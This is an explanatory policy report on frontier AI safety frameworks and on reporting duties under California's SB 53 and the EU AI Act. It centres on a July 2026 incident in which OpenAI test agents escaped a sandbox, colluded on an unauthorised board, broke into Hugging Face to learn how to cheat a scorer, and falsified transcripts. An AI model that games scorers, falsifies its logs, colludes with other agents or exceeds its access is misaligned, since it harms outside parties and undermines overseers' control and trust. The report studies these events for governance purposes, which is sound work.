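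By late September OpenAI wanted written safety arguments before it continued any frontier reinforcement learning run, and it was still working on a framework to codify the practice. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes full safety cases, the structured arguments that aviation and nuclear power use, as an "aspirational north star".

### From categories of harm to stages of use

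OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, of 18 November 2026, arranges safeguards by where a model is in its life. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report, summarises the three stages:

1. During research, the model trains and runs in isolation. OpenAI says it cannot yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm at this stage, so it relies on containment and monitoring.
2. During internal deployment, staff use the model for real work, and it can reach the internet, company messages and source code. OpenAI depends more on the model's alignment, with filters and monitoring as support.
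3. During external deployment, customers use it too. OpenAI adds outside testing for its most capable models and investigates misuse after release.

A model must pass a safety review to move to the next stage. OpenAI may stop training or withhold a release if the evidence falls short of its standard.

Before a model leaves isolation, OpenAI now tests it for specific failures, such as getting around security restrictions, and replays records from its coding assistant, Codex, to see how the model tends to behave. It also tests how easily people can monitor the model. This is the important change from April 2025, when such tendencies belonged to research categories and mattered mainly if a model was dangerous in some other way. They can now affect a decision about any frontier model that OpenAI wants its staff to use. How strict this is depends on what evidence reviewers will accept, which is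 harder for an outsider to check than a score in a hacking test.

OpenAI's incident policy also covers near misses. Under the policy, OpenAI investigates a failed safeguard whether or not anyone was harmed, and discloses the failure when it considers this possible and appropriate. Any employee can nominate an incident for publication, and the Safety Advisory Group settles disagreements. OpenAI would therefore investigate an escape that hurt nobody, although SB 53 would probably not require a report. But OpenAI makes the final decision about disclosure, which a legal reporting duty would not leave to the company.

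### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a review by the model-evaluation organisation METR, lists conditions for halting development among the features that companies' policies share. Anthropic has since moved away from such conditions.

Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set fixed capability thresholds. If a model reached one, Anthropic had to have a specified level of protection in place or pause. The February 2026 version dropped the unilateral commitment to pause. It separated what Anthropic would do by itself from what Anthropic thought the whole industry should do, and relied on a published roadmap of safety goals and regular risk reports. In these reports, Anthropic argues from evidence about its current models and safeguards that the remaining risk is acceptable.

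A risk report can cover things that a threshold misses, such as how a model behaves and how much access it has inside the company, but it makes it harder to say in advance what would force the company to stop. Days before OpenAI announced its pause in August, Anthropic said that its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). To dispute that, a reader would have to judge the report's whole argument rather than compare two numbers, as they could with a threshold.

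Anthropic's February 2026 policy covers automated research, help with chemical and biological weapons, and "high-stakes sabotage", in which a model that people rely on heavily uses its access to cause damage. The sabotage category gives misalignment its own category, but the policy has no equivalent for manipulation of the public.

Google DeepMind kept thresholds, which it calls critical capability levels. In the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, they cover weapons, cyberattacks, AI research and harmful manipulation. The manipulation threshold concerns a model that someone could misuse to cause severe harm by substantially changing people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. Google DeepMind added this threshold five months after OpenAI removed persuasion from its own framework, so the two companies disagreed about whether such frameworks should cover the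 risk.

Google DeepMind's approach to misalignment was still exploratory. It set levels of "instrumental reasoning" based on whether a model has enough awareness of its situation and enough stealth to undermine human control if nobody takes further precautions. These levels measure a model's ability to undermine control but not how likely it is to try.

### How widely companies look

A list of categories cannot include a danger nobody has thought of, so it matters whether companies also search for new dangers. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, examined the twelve published frameworks for the non-profit SaferAI. They adapted 65 weighted criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, scored each company on each criterion, and gave quotations and reasons for all 780 scores.

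Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. The median score for identifying risks was 16%. This category includes classifying known dangers, searching for unknown ones and working out how each could cause harm.

Stelling and colleagues also calculated a "peer ceiling" from the best score any company achieved on each criterion. If one company scores 50% for its search for unknown risks and 10% for explaining how harm happens, and another scores 10% and 50%, each averages 30% with equal weights, but the ceiling is 50%. For identifying risks, the actual ceiling was 47%, almost three times the median. Companies could therefore improve considerably by copying one another.

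Most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for unknown risks. They focused on a few categories fixed in advance, such as weapons and cyberattacks. Their measures against loss of control were also weak and consisted mostly of research plans.

The scores measure what a company has written, so a company that searches thoroughly without promising to do so scores badly, while one that makes the promise and ignores it scores well. Stelling and colleagues mainly checked whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. They acknowledge that scoring involves judgment and that low marks may be natural in such a young field. The ratings also predate Anthropic's new policy and OpenAI's changes of 2026. Even so, a few harsh judgments are unlikely to explain a near-zero score for most of the industry on one criterion.

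### Harms that accumulate

The strongest candidates for a missing category are harms that build up slowly. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and others, argues that governments, companies and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people. A state needs taxpayers and officials, and a company needs workers. If AI systems take over this work, the dependence weakens, and people lose their means of influencing these institutions. This can happen without any AI rebelling, because each replacement may save money, and those who refuse to make it fall behind their competitors.

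Atoosa Kasirzadeh makes a related distinction in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025) between "decisive" catastrophes, caused by one overwhelming event such as a takeover by a superintelligent system, and "accumulative" ones, caused by many smaller disruptions, including manipulation, cyberattacks and economic shocks. These disruptions weaken society's institutions and reinforce one another until an event that a healthier society would have survived causes collapse.

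A framework that examines one model at a time can easily miss such a process. Suppose ten developers release a total of forty models, and each model leads a government to hand over one more percentage point of its decisions to AI. AI systems would then make 40% of the decisions, even though no single release made much difference and every developer could truthfully report that its models were below its thresholds.

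A slow loss of human influence could pass OpenAI's "instantaneous or irremediable" test if it became impossible to reverse, although critics often say that such harms fail it. The test requires only one of the two conditions, and an irreversible loss would be irremediable. But it is hard to know when the loss has become permanent. At most points along the way, people could still reverse it in principle, and by the time they clearly can't, a test is of little use.

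The "measurable" condition is a more serious obstacle. Disempowerment depends on how institutions respond to a model, which a developer cannot observe in a laboratory. Anyone who wants to add it to a framework has to answer the objection that a threshold cannot constrain a company if nobody can measure it. A promise to prevent "unacceptable loss of human influence" would let a company claim compliance in almost any circumstances. Stelling and colleagues found that this is already a problem for ordinary risks. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, often because it used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without conditions anyone could check.

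The objection is convincing if the only available duty is to stop at a threshold. But a company could also take on duties that need no threshold, such as publishing yearly figures on how many hiring or welfare decisions its customers automate, and an official could check whether it had. These figures would give governments evidence that nobody currently has to collect, though they would not prevent disempowerment, and one developer could not do much about it alone. Mowshowitz also objects that the Preparedness Framework covers only "specific named and measurable things that might go wrong".

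### When a company's own rules become law

Until 2026, a company that broke its safety framework mainly risked its reputation. SB 53 now lets California fine a large developer for breaking its framework, so the state can enforce a threshold that the company set itself. The law also forbids misleading statements about compliance.

This gives companies a reason to promise less or to keep their promises vague. OpenAI's safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but it is unclear what level of assurance would be enough, as the safety researcher Zach Stein-Perlman complained in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. The Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, has tested the law's reach by accusing OpenAI of breaking its own rules.

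#### The February complaint

The first accusation concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026 and rated High for cybersecurity. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports the Midas Project's argument that OpenAI had not put in place the misalignment safeguards this rating required.

OpenAI replied that the wording was "ambiguous". It said the safeguards were needed only if a model combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, and that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked such autonomy. The Midas Project answered that OpenAI could not prove this, because an earlier and less advanced model had already led international tests of autonomous work.

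The framework's text gives each side some support. In the table of tracked risks, the column on required safeguards lists protection against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment", with no second condition. The phrase "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability" appears only in the neighbouring column, which explains the danger. On a plain reading, the requirement does not depend on that capability, which favours the Midas Project. OpenAI can argue that the requirement exists only because of the danger described beside it. It could also ask for proof that its internal use was large-scale, since the requirement does not mention public release.

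OpenAI left long-range autonomy off its main list of risks and made it a research category because the threat was not well enough understood to track. But by the company's own interpretation, a legally enforceable duty then depended on whether a model had this capability, so OpenAI still needed to measure it. It admitted that it had no definitive test and had relied on proxy tests and the judgment of its own experts.

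The attorney general's office said it was committed to enforcing the law but would not comment on any possible investigation.

#### The September complaint

On 28 May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), to meet its legal duties. It serves as OpenAI's framework under SB 53 and as a public summary of the one that the EU's code of practice requires. It covers the four risks the code requires, which put loss of control and harmful manipulation back on OpenAI's formal list after the company's own five conditions had kept them off.

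OpenAI defines three tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. A model reaches the second tier for loss of control if, among other things, it can reliably evade several kinds of test. At the third tier, monitoring "cannot reliably detect or rule out evasion of human control", so an evaluator would have to show that the company's best monitoring tools no longer work. OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, except those for self-improvement. It published no tiers for harmful manipulation because it considers monitoring after release more useful than testing before it. The EU code requires measurable tiers for all four risks, but the full framework that OpenAI gives the AI Office may contain more than the public summary.

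In September 2026, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 at least three times that year. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI assigned no risk tiers in its safety reports on the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. Instead, it assessed the models under its Preparedness Framework, which has no category for loss of control. OpenAI said it was confident that it complied with the law. It called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and said a newer document explained how its practices met legal requirements.

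The missing tiers do not prove a violation, because OpenAI did not explicitly promise to publish a tier for every risk. It wrote that it uses tiers "where appropriate and practicable" and publishes details of its assessments in safety reports "or in other reporting". The absence of any assessment of loss of control is harder to defend. SB 53 requires developers to summarise their catastrophic risk assessments at release, including any assessment of whether a model could evade its developer's control. If OpenAI did assess this risk, it should have included that assessment in the summary.

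The complaint is weaker on manipulation, because SB 53 does not list it as a catastrophic risk and OpenAI had no tier to assign for it. The new document also makes future complaints harder. OpenAI names it as its framework under SB 53 and says that the Preparedness Framework may go beyond what the law requires. The company could therefore argue that breaking a promise found only in the Preparedness Framework, such as the promise to halt development of a Critical model, would not violate SB 53.

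## The July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion, tested against each set of categories

In July 2026 OpenAI ran an internal test of how well its models could hack. To measure this accurately, it switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks and confined the models to an isolated environment. Some of the agents escaped, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI had told the models to hack, but not to attack another company. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that Hugging Face recorded more than 17,000 automated actions and shut the intrusion down itself, days before OpenAI connected it with the test.

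### What the investigators found

OpenAI let Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, all outsiders, examine the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they reconstructed events from about 1,300 transcripts and the messages the agents sent one another.

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant each to work alone. About 1,200 found a way to communicate on an unauthorised message board. In five days they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

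Many of the agents attacked Hugging Face in the hope of finding records that would show how the test's automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. The test's developers estimate that 30–40% of its target programs can't be broken into in the way the task requires, so an agent given one of these could not pass honestly. OpenAI first said that the models wanted the answers to the test, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that understanding the scorer mattered more, since many of the agents were already confident that their task was impossible. The agents recognised that the attack was out of bounds and unethical, but they joined because they thought it would help the group's research into cheating and because they were generally inclined to help their "peers".

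OpenAI limited the investigation to the attacking agents' behaviour between 26 June and 13 July. The investigators agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach went or how the company responded. They had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. They caught these agents making mistakes and could not rule out that some of the analysis was deliberately misleading. The counts of agents and messages are fairly reliable because the investigators could check them against two sets of records, but their account of the attacking agents' goals is less certain.

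### Categories that the attack never reached

Several sets of rules don't apply to such an event. No provider had sold these agents for a use on the EU AI Act's high-risk list, and the agents didn't make the kinds of decisions about individuals that Colorado and New York City regulate. China's question banks would not detect an attack by agents in a private test, and its latest governance framework covers agents but isn't binding.

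The attack was also far too small to count as "severe harm" under OpenAI's framework. The remaining categories are in the laws that California and the EU wrote for the most capable models.

### California's four reporting clauses

On 10 August Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Snow was plainly right about three of the act's four kinds of critical safety incident.

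The clause on stolen or altered model weights applies only if there is a death or bodily injury. Nobody has reported either, so the clause does not apply, regardless of what the agents reached inside OpenAI's network.

The clause on loss of control does not cover this event either, again because nobody was hurt. It otherwise looks like the obvious category, since hundreds of agents spent days doing things that OpenAI had not asked for.

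A third clause covers a catastrophic risk that materialises. The conduct fits fairly well, because SB 53 lists cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, but the harm was far too small to meet the act's threshold. According to a summary on the OECD's incident monitor, the attackers stole no customer data. The monitor still classes the event as an AI incident because a malfunction led directly to an attack on another company's infrastructure (OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026)). That classification is machine-generated and has no legal effect, but it matches ordinary usage better than the California act does.

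The remaining clause covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. Wijk and colleagues published the most relevant evidence sixteen days after Snow spoke. They found that agents had falsified parts of at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those examined. In those parts, the record showed a different action from the one the agent had taken.

Whether this counts depends first on who or what the agents were deceiving. In every case the investigators saw, the agents' written reasoning about falsifying records concerned the automated scorer, not people. OpenAI could argue that a scorer only marks a test, so fooling it does not subvert any control. The state could answer that OpenAI ran the test and relied on its records. A lorry driver who tampers with the device that logs driving hours has deceived the employer, even if the driver was thinking only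 about the device. But the clause covers deception used "to subvert" controls or monitoring, which suggests that the purpose matters, and the agents' purpose was to pass the test.

SB 53 excludes deception during an evaluation only if the evaluation was designed to elicit it, and OpenAI was testing for hacking. The exclusion is therefore a weaker defence than KQED and Mission Local suggest, since both describe the act as leaving out incidents that occur during an evaluation. The impossible tasks made cheating more likely, but OpenAI had assigned them by mistake, not to see whether the agents would falsify records.

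Finally, the deception must demonstrate a "materially increased catastrophic risk". All the falsifications the investigators found were small and easy to spot, and most seem to have been trials of a technique. But agents shared the technique with each other while hundreds of them were attacking a real company. The investigators also warned that they might have missed subtler cases, because successful deception is hard to find.

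Whether the deception clause applies is therefore arguable, though OpenAI has the stronger argument on the question of purpose. If the falsified logs did trigger the clause, the company's 15 days would have started when it discovered the incident, a date outsiders don't know.

### The case for a narrow reporting duty

A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services defended the result, telling Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company ...". This principle is sensible because AI companies have laptops stolen and receive fraudulent emails like any other company, and an office that received a report about each incident would have trouble finding the important ones.

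But in this case the company's own models were the attackers. A legislature could separate the two situations by requiring a report whenever a model gains access to a system that its developer had no permission to enter. This rule would cover the attack on Hugging Face but not a stolen laptop. It would also cover the incidents Anthropic disclosed on 31 July, in which an Anthropic model entered three organisations' systems during testing. An official could apply the rule without estimating the risk of a catastrophe.

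Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the August hearing, said it was "no secret" that no frontier company met the act's reporting thresholds when the legislature passed it. She added that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. A state that receives no reports cannot easily tell whether there have been no reportable incidents or companies have failed to report them.

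### Whether SB 1047 would have applied

Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the attack. His claim is plausible because the vetoed bill covered near misses that increased the risk of critical harm, and hundreds of unsupervised agents breaking into a company is fairly good evidence that the risk had increased. OpenAI might have replied that an intrusion the victim could stop without help is weak evidence of a risk of mass casualties.

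A duty to report near misses might have mattered more in the spring. According to *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI saw models escaping their test environment in late May and let the evaluation continue. If the company had told the state then, someone with no interest in finishing the test could have asked why it was still running. It is less certain that a brief escape in May would have met SB 1047's standard. If OpenAI continued the test because it considered the escape harmless, it probably would not have reported it.

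Supporters of SB 1047 also point to its yearly audits. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, the advocacy group that sponsored SB 53, said that SB 1047 would have let the state begin mandatory audits and require measures against such incidents. A former OpenAI employee estimated that it would have sped up state AI policy by about two years. These are guesses about a law that never took effect. Wiener, who was running for Congress at the time, had an interest in vindicating the bill. In July he told KQED that he still considered SB 53 strong.

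OpenAI's leadership had opposed SB 1047, but after the attack the company publicly called for legislators to strengthen SB 53. Governor Newsom's office told critics that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". But the act's yearly review does not cover the definition of an incident, so legislators would have to change the definition on their own initiative.

Members of Congress Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, who opposed the first bill, told Mission Local that they did not regret their opposition. Khanna wants a federal institute to regulate reinforcement learning, which he blames for the incident. Such an institute could set one rule for every state, but the United States still has no comprehensive federal law on AI.

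California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation into the attack. On 16 November the state sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, November 2026). The allegation is about OpenAI's conduct before the attack, whereas SB 53's four clauses cover what a company must tell the state afterwards. A court that accepted the allegation would treat the harm as foreseeable and traceable to OpenAI, and would not need to find 50 victims to do so.

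The escapes in May help the state argue that the intrusion was foreseeable. OpenAI can argue that seeing a few models leave a test environment did not give it reason to expect 700 agents to attack another company together.

### Whether the EU's reporting duty applied

The argument under EU law is more about whether the law covered the test than about how much damage the agents did. Article 55 of the AI Act requires reports of serious incidents "without undue delay" (act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). But Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development done before a model is on the market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used in research before their release (SpringLex's *Preamble Recitals*).

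cep's *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, a commentary from a European policy think tank, applies these provisions strictly. The test was internal and the model was unreleased, so the Act did not cover the episode and no clear reporting duty existed. Barry Scannell, a partner at the Irish law firm William Fry, likewise told Euronews that the Act plainly does not apply to development and testing.

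*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Hannes Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues instead that the attack was reportable under the AI Act, but that future incidents may not be.

One good argument for their side is that not all the agents ran on an unreleased model. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol. The European Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, points out that GPT-5.6 Sol was a product available in Europe, so its provider had to report serious incidents. Five per cent of 700 is about 35 agents:

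0.05 × 700 = 35

Neither Article 55 nor the definition of a serious incident specifies how large a released model's part in an incident must be. The definition, quoted in DLA Piper (2025), covers an incident that "directly or indirectly" leads to one of the listed harms, so 35 agents might be enough. But if OpenAI had run the same test on the research model alone, this argument would not apply, even though the damage to Hugging Face could have been just as great.

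A second argument, which does not rely on the released model, is that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, reports that it is unclear how this applies to a model that leaves a contained test and affects real systems. OpenAI did not choose to test its agents on Hugging Face, so "testing in real-world conditions" does not describe the incident well. But it would be strange if an unplanned attack on a company kept the exemption when a planned trial with the company's consent would lose it.

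*You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that the AI Act may cover models that a company uses only internally. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (Wernick and Meding, 2025) had already argued that the Act's duties could reach researchers in many more cases than people assume. If these papers are right, companies cannot avoid the Act just by keeping their strongest models internal. But a broad reading would weaken the exemption for research, which legislators created so that scientists could experiment without first meeting the requirements for a product.

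Even if the Act covered the test, the attack would still have to be a serious incident. The harms that qualify are death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The break-in killed nobody, and Hugging Face stopped it, so harm to property looks like the category most likely to apply. The attack would qualify more easily under the EU's code of practice, because the code treats cybersecurity breaches separately. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, signatories have five days to report such a breach, and fifteen days to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

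### What OpenAI reported and what it did not

OpenAI notified the AI Office of the attack on Hugging Face. The company could have done so as a precaution, so the notification doesn't settle whether the law required it.

OpenAI did not file a report about RubyGems, an online registry of software. Independent security researchers reported in September that OpenAI's agents had targeted the registry in May, partly to exploit a newly discovered flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to collect public information, and that it could not confirm the claim about the flaw. A Commission spokesperson told the news site Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal report. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* infers that the company may be reading "serious incident" narrowly,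 and notes that the law isn't clear about how serious an incident has to be.

Press accounts differ on whether OpenAI reported a third case, in which its agents took over a German-language wiki and used it as a message board. Euractiv reported on 18 September that OpenAI had not notified the AI Office, while The Next Web reports that the Commission confirmed a filing. Nobody stole anything, and no measurable harm is known. The Next Web notes that no obvious reporting deadline applies when a model behaves in ways nobody intended but causes no concrete damage.

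In all three cases, agents used other people's systems without permission, and the strength of the argument for reporting depended mostly on the amount of damage. Ranking the cases this way is reasonable from the victim's point of view, but the wiki may be as informative as the attack on Hugging Face about whether OpenAI can control its agents, because the agents had again found a place to communicate. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, observe that companies currently decide how, when and what to report after such escapes.

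### The AI Office starts to enforce

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August, about three weeks after the attack, although the duties it enforces had already applied for a year. An implementing regulation followed on 10 August. It covers how providers must give the Commission access to a model for evaluation, how the Commission appoints independent experts and how it runs proceedings that may end in a fine (Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*).

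The European Commission says the scientific panel that advises it held a special meeting on 9 October about loss-of-control incidents and how easily people can monitor models. Five days later Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president responsible for technology, announced that the AI Office had sent its first requests for information, which covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic received requests because the Office found the documents they had volunteered insufficient.

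A second round of questions covered how many incidents had occurred, how many had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments. Both companies had answered by 24 November. A Commission spokesperson declined to make the number of incidents public, according to the Taiwanese news report *彭博：AI測試駭入外部 歐盟擬正式查兩家* (黃, 2026). The EU's regulator may therefore now have incident figures that the public lacks.

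In early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies and could open them that month or in January, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Officially, the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies. It has not found either company in breach. The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

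The Commission seems to have two ways to apply the Act despite its research exemption. An unnamed official told Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the Act at the testing stage, but that the Act could apply once a model had escaped and affected the EU market. The official also said that Hugging Face has customers in the EU. People familiar with the plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could also count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

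The official's argument matches common sense, but it makes a company's duties depend on where its model goes. If the agents had broken into a firm with customers only in Brazil, the same failure at OpenAI would have fallen outside the Act. The argument about risk assessment avoids this problem because it concerns what a provider should have done beforehand. But it is harder to reconcile with an exemption for research, unless the Commission can tie the missing assessment to a model already on the market. According to MLex, some EU lawmakers and legal experts would rather amend the Act to cover models in testing.

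### One model or a population of agents

The EU code's definition of loss of control and SB 53's clause on deception both refer to a single model. Much of the danger in the July intrusion came from many copies of two models acting together.

Wijk and colleagues found that the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even with a great deal of time. An invented example shows why numbers and communication matter so much. Suppose each of 700 agents has a 1 in 1,000 chance of discovering some useful technique. If they work alone, fewer than one of them is likely to have it at the end:

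700 × 0.001 = 0.7

If they can share discoveries, all 700 have the technique as soon as any one of them finds it. The probability of that is

1 − 0.999⁷⁰⁰ ≈ 50%

An evaluator who tested one agent would see it fail 999 times in 1,000 and might reasonably conclude that the model lacked the capability.

The agents also organised themselves. One acted as a coordinator and sent roughly a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. Nine of the 30 agents that the investigators sampled at random had received work from it, directly or through other agents. Agents developed words for claiming shared equipment or telling others to stop. Their coordination sometimes broke down into conflict.

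Some agents ran experiments that would probably make them fail their own task, to give the others information about the scorer. The coordinator assigned recruiters, who looked for agents with little computing budget left and pressed them to volunteer.

This is the clearest sign of emergent agency in the episode. An agent trying only to pass its own test would have refused. The group was seeking a general way to cheat the scorer, at the expense of some of its members. OpenAI had not designed this goal or the division of labour used to pursue it.

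Part of this behaviour may have more ordinary explanations. Agents may have treated messages from other agents as instructions. An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, so some of the cooperation may have been a trained habit appearing in the wrong situation. That would still be unintended, but easier to correct than a general tendency of capable agents to band together. The investigators also suspected that the model they used to read the transcripts exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the agents were.

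The agents were dangerous even though each one could be stopped, and for several days nobody was directing what they did together. Many agents' runs, including those of all the main coordinators the investigators identified, had ended by the morning of 12 July, and the attack weakened soon afterwards. On the Apollo Research scale of loss of control, the attack would count only as a "deviation", because the damage was far below $1.4 billion. It is easier to classify as a loss of control under the EU code, whose wording covers the ability to direct a model as well as the ability to shut it down.

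The EU code lists collusion between AI systems as a source of risk, so a signatory cannot properly assess a model that will run as thousands of copies by treating each copy as if it ran alone. But the code's risk tiers depend on a model's capabilities. What the 700 agents could do together also depended on how many were running, for how long, and whether they could communicate. A company can change all of these without changing the model.

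Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt observe that the AI Act assumes a system with clear boundaries, an assumption that fits this intrusion especially poorly. Agents joined the board from several separate launches and left when their runs ended, so the group that broke into Hugging Face was not the group that had set up the board three days earlier. Investigators can name the two models involved but would have trouble identifying the "system" that carried out the attack. The European Commission, on its website for questions about the Act, called its regulatory thinking on AI agents "only preliminary at this stage".

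A rule for populations of agents could start with facts that an inspector can check, such as how many agents a developer runs at once, how long they run and which channels they can use to communicate. Like training compute, this would be a proxy, and it would apply to unreleased models. But a developer can report only the channels it knows about. Before the message board was discovered, a company that trusted that its agents were isolated would have reported tens of thousands of agents with no way to communicate.

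## What developers measure, and how far the categories explain it

By the time OpenAI's agents worked together against Hugging Face, the EU's code of practice had for a year listed collusion between AI systems as a source of risk. A regulator learns little from such a listing unless somebody also tests for the danger. Prandi, Suriani and colleagues looked for such tests in August 2025, a month after the final code appeared. For *Bench-2-CoP* (2025), they sorted 194,955 questions from six public benchmarks by the capabilities and propensities that the code names, and found none about collusion.

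### Sorting the questions

Prandi and colleagues reviewed documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google to see which benchmarks developers use. They left out tests of pure coding and mathematics, and added Humanity's Last Exam, a newer set of expert-written questions. Nearly 60% of the collection comes from MMLU, a set of exam questions on 57 subjects. Another 30% comes from BBQ, which tests whether a model relies on social stereotypes.

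A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, labelled the questions. To check its work, experts labelled a sample of 597 by hand and measured the agreement with a statistic called Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The model scored 0.75 on capabilities and 0.82 on propensities, which is good. But the check is much more informative about common labels than about rare ones. The model found only 31 questions on offensive cyber capabilities in the whole collection, and a sample of 597 would contain, on average, about a tenth of one:

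597 × 31 ÷ 194,955 ≈ 0.1

The experts therefore had almost no chance to find out how well the model recognises questions about cyberattacks.

The code does not specify which capabilities and propensities belong to which of its four risks, so Prandi and colleagues decided this themselves and then added up the labels.

| Risk in the EU code | Share of all questions | Questions on the danger itself |
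|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 88.2% | 642 on manipulating, persuading or deceiving people |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | 1.7% | 17 on such weapons |
| Cyber offence | 0.8% | 31 on offensive cyber capabilities |
| Loss of control | 0.4% | 5 on autonomy; none on evading oversight, self-replication or automated AI research |

### What the 88.2% counts

The first row makes manipulation look like almost all that developers test for because it includes hallucination and bias, which account for 160,889 (94%) of the 171,846 labels behind the figure. An MMLU history question counts as a test for manipulation because giving the wrong date for a battle counts as a hallucination. Such a mistake bears little resemblance to the "strategic distortion" of beliefs that the code describes. Only 642 questions, 0.3% of the collection, deal with manipulation directly.

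The figure for loss of control has a similar problem. Of its 844 labels, 813 are for misalignment, and most of the questions with that label test knowledge of ethical theories. A model could accurately explain Kant's view of lying and still deceive its developer. One question can also have several labels, so adding up the labels counts some questions more than once.

The study is good evidence that the best-known public benchmarks barely test for the dangers in the code, but much weaker evidence about what companies test. Developers run their own tests of dangerous capabilities or hire specialists to do so. They often keep the questions secret, because a published question may end up in a model's training data, and a detailed question about growing a virus may itself be dangerous.

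Prandi and colleagues acknowledge that companies use confidential evaluations. Their collection excludes tests from SecureBio, a non-profit that studies catastrophic biological risks, although their review found that OpenAI and Anthropic used them. They argue that private evaluations are no substitute for a public standard. That is fair, since an outsider can't easily compare two companies' private results, but it doesn't show that nobody looks for these dangers.

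The study also can't show whether the code changed anything. All six benchmarks are older than the final code, so the figures describe the situation before the code could have had much effect.

### A dashboard built around the EU's list

By September 2026, outside researchers had organised a public set of tests around the code's four risks. In *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) graded 18 models on 1,188 items from 19 benchmarks.

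They run each item in its published form but don't grade that result, because the item may have been in the model's training data. They then reword the request, change its tone, present it differently, or ask the model to reconsider its answer. They also build a fictional workplace around the request, with documents, earlier messages and some pressure to finish the task. The dashboard can show a model's average score or a score based on its worst answer to each item. The worst-case scores are about 15 to 37 points lower than the averages, so a model with a respectable average may still give dangerous help when someone phrases the request differently.

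Manipulation was the hardest risk to test this way. A human reviewer judged that only four of eight reworded manipulation items still tested for the original harm, compared with seven of eight for cyberattacks. The samples are tiny, but the difference is plausible because rewording rarely changes whether a message requests malware, but it can change whether a message manipulates people.

The tests are also unevenly spread. The dashboard lists eleven under manipulation, five under cyber offence, three under weapons and one under loss of control. (These 20 rows cover 19 benchmarks, apparently because some rows share a source.) Three of the weapons and cyber offence tests don't count towards the grades.

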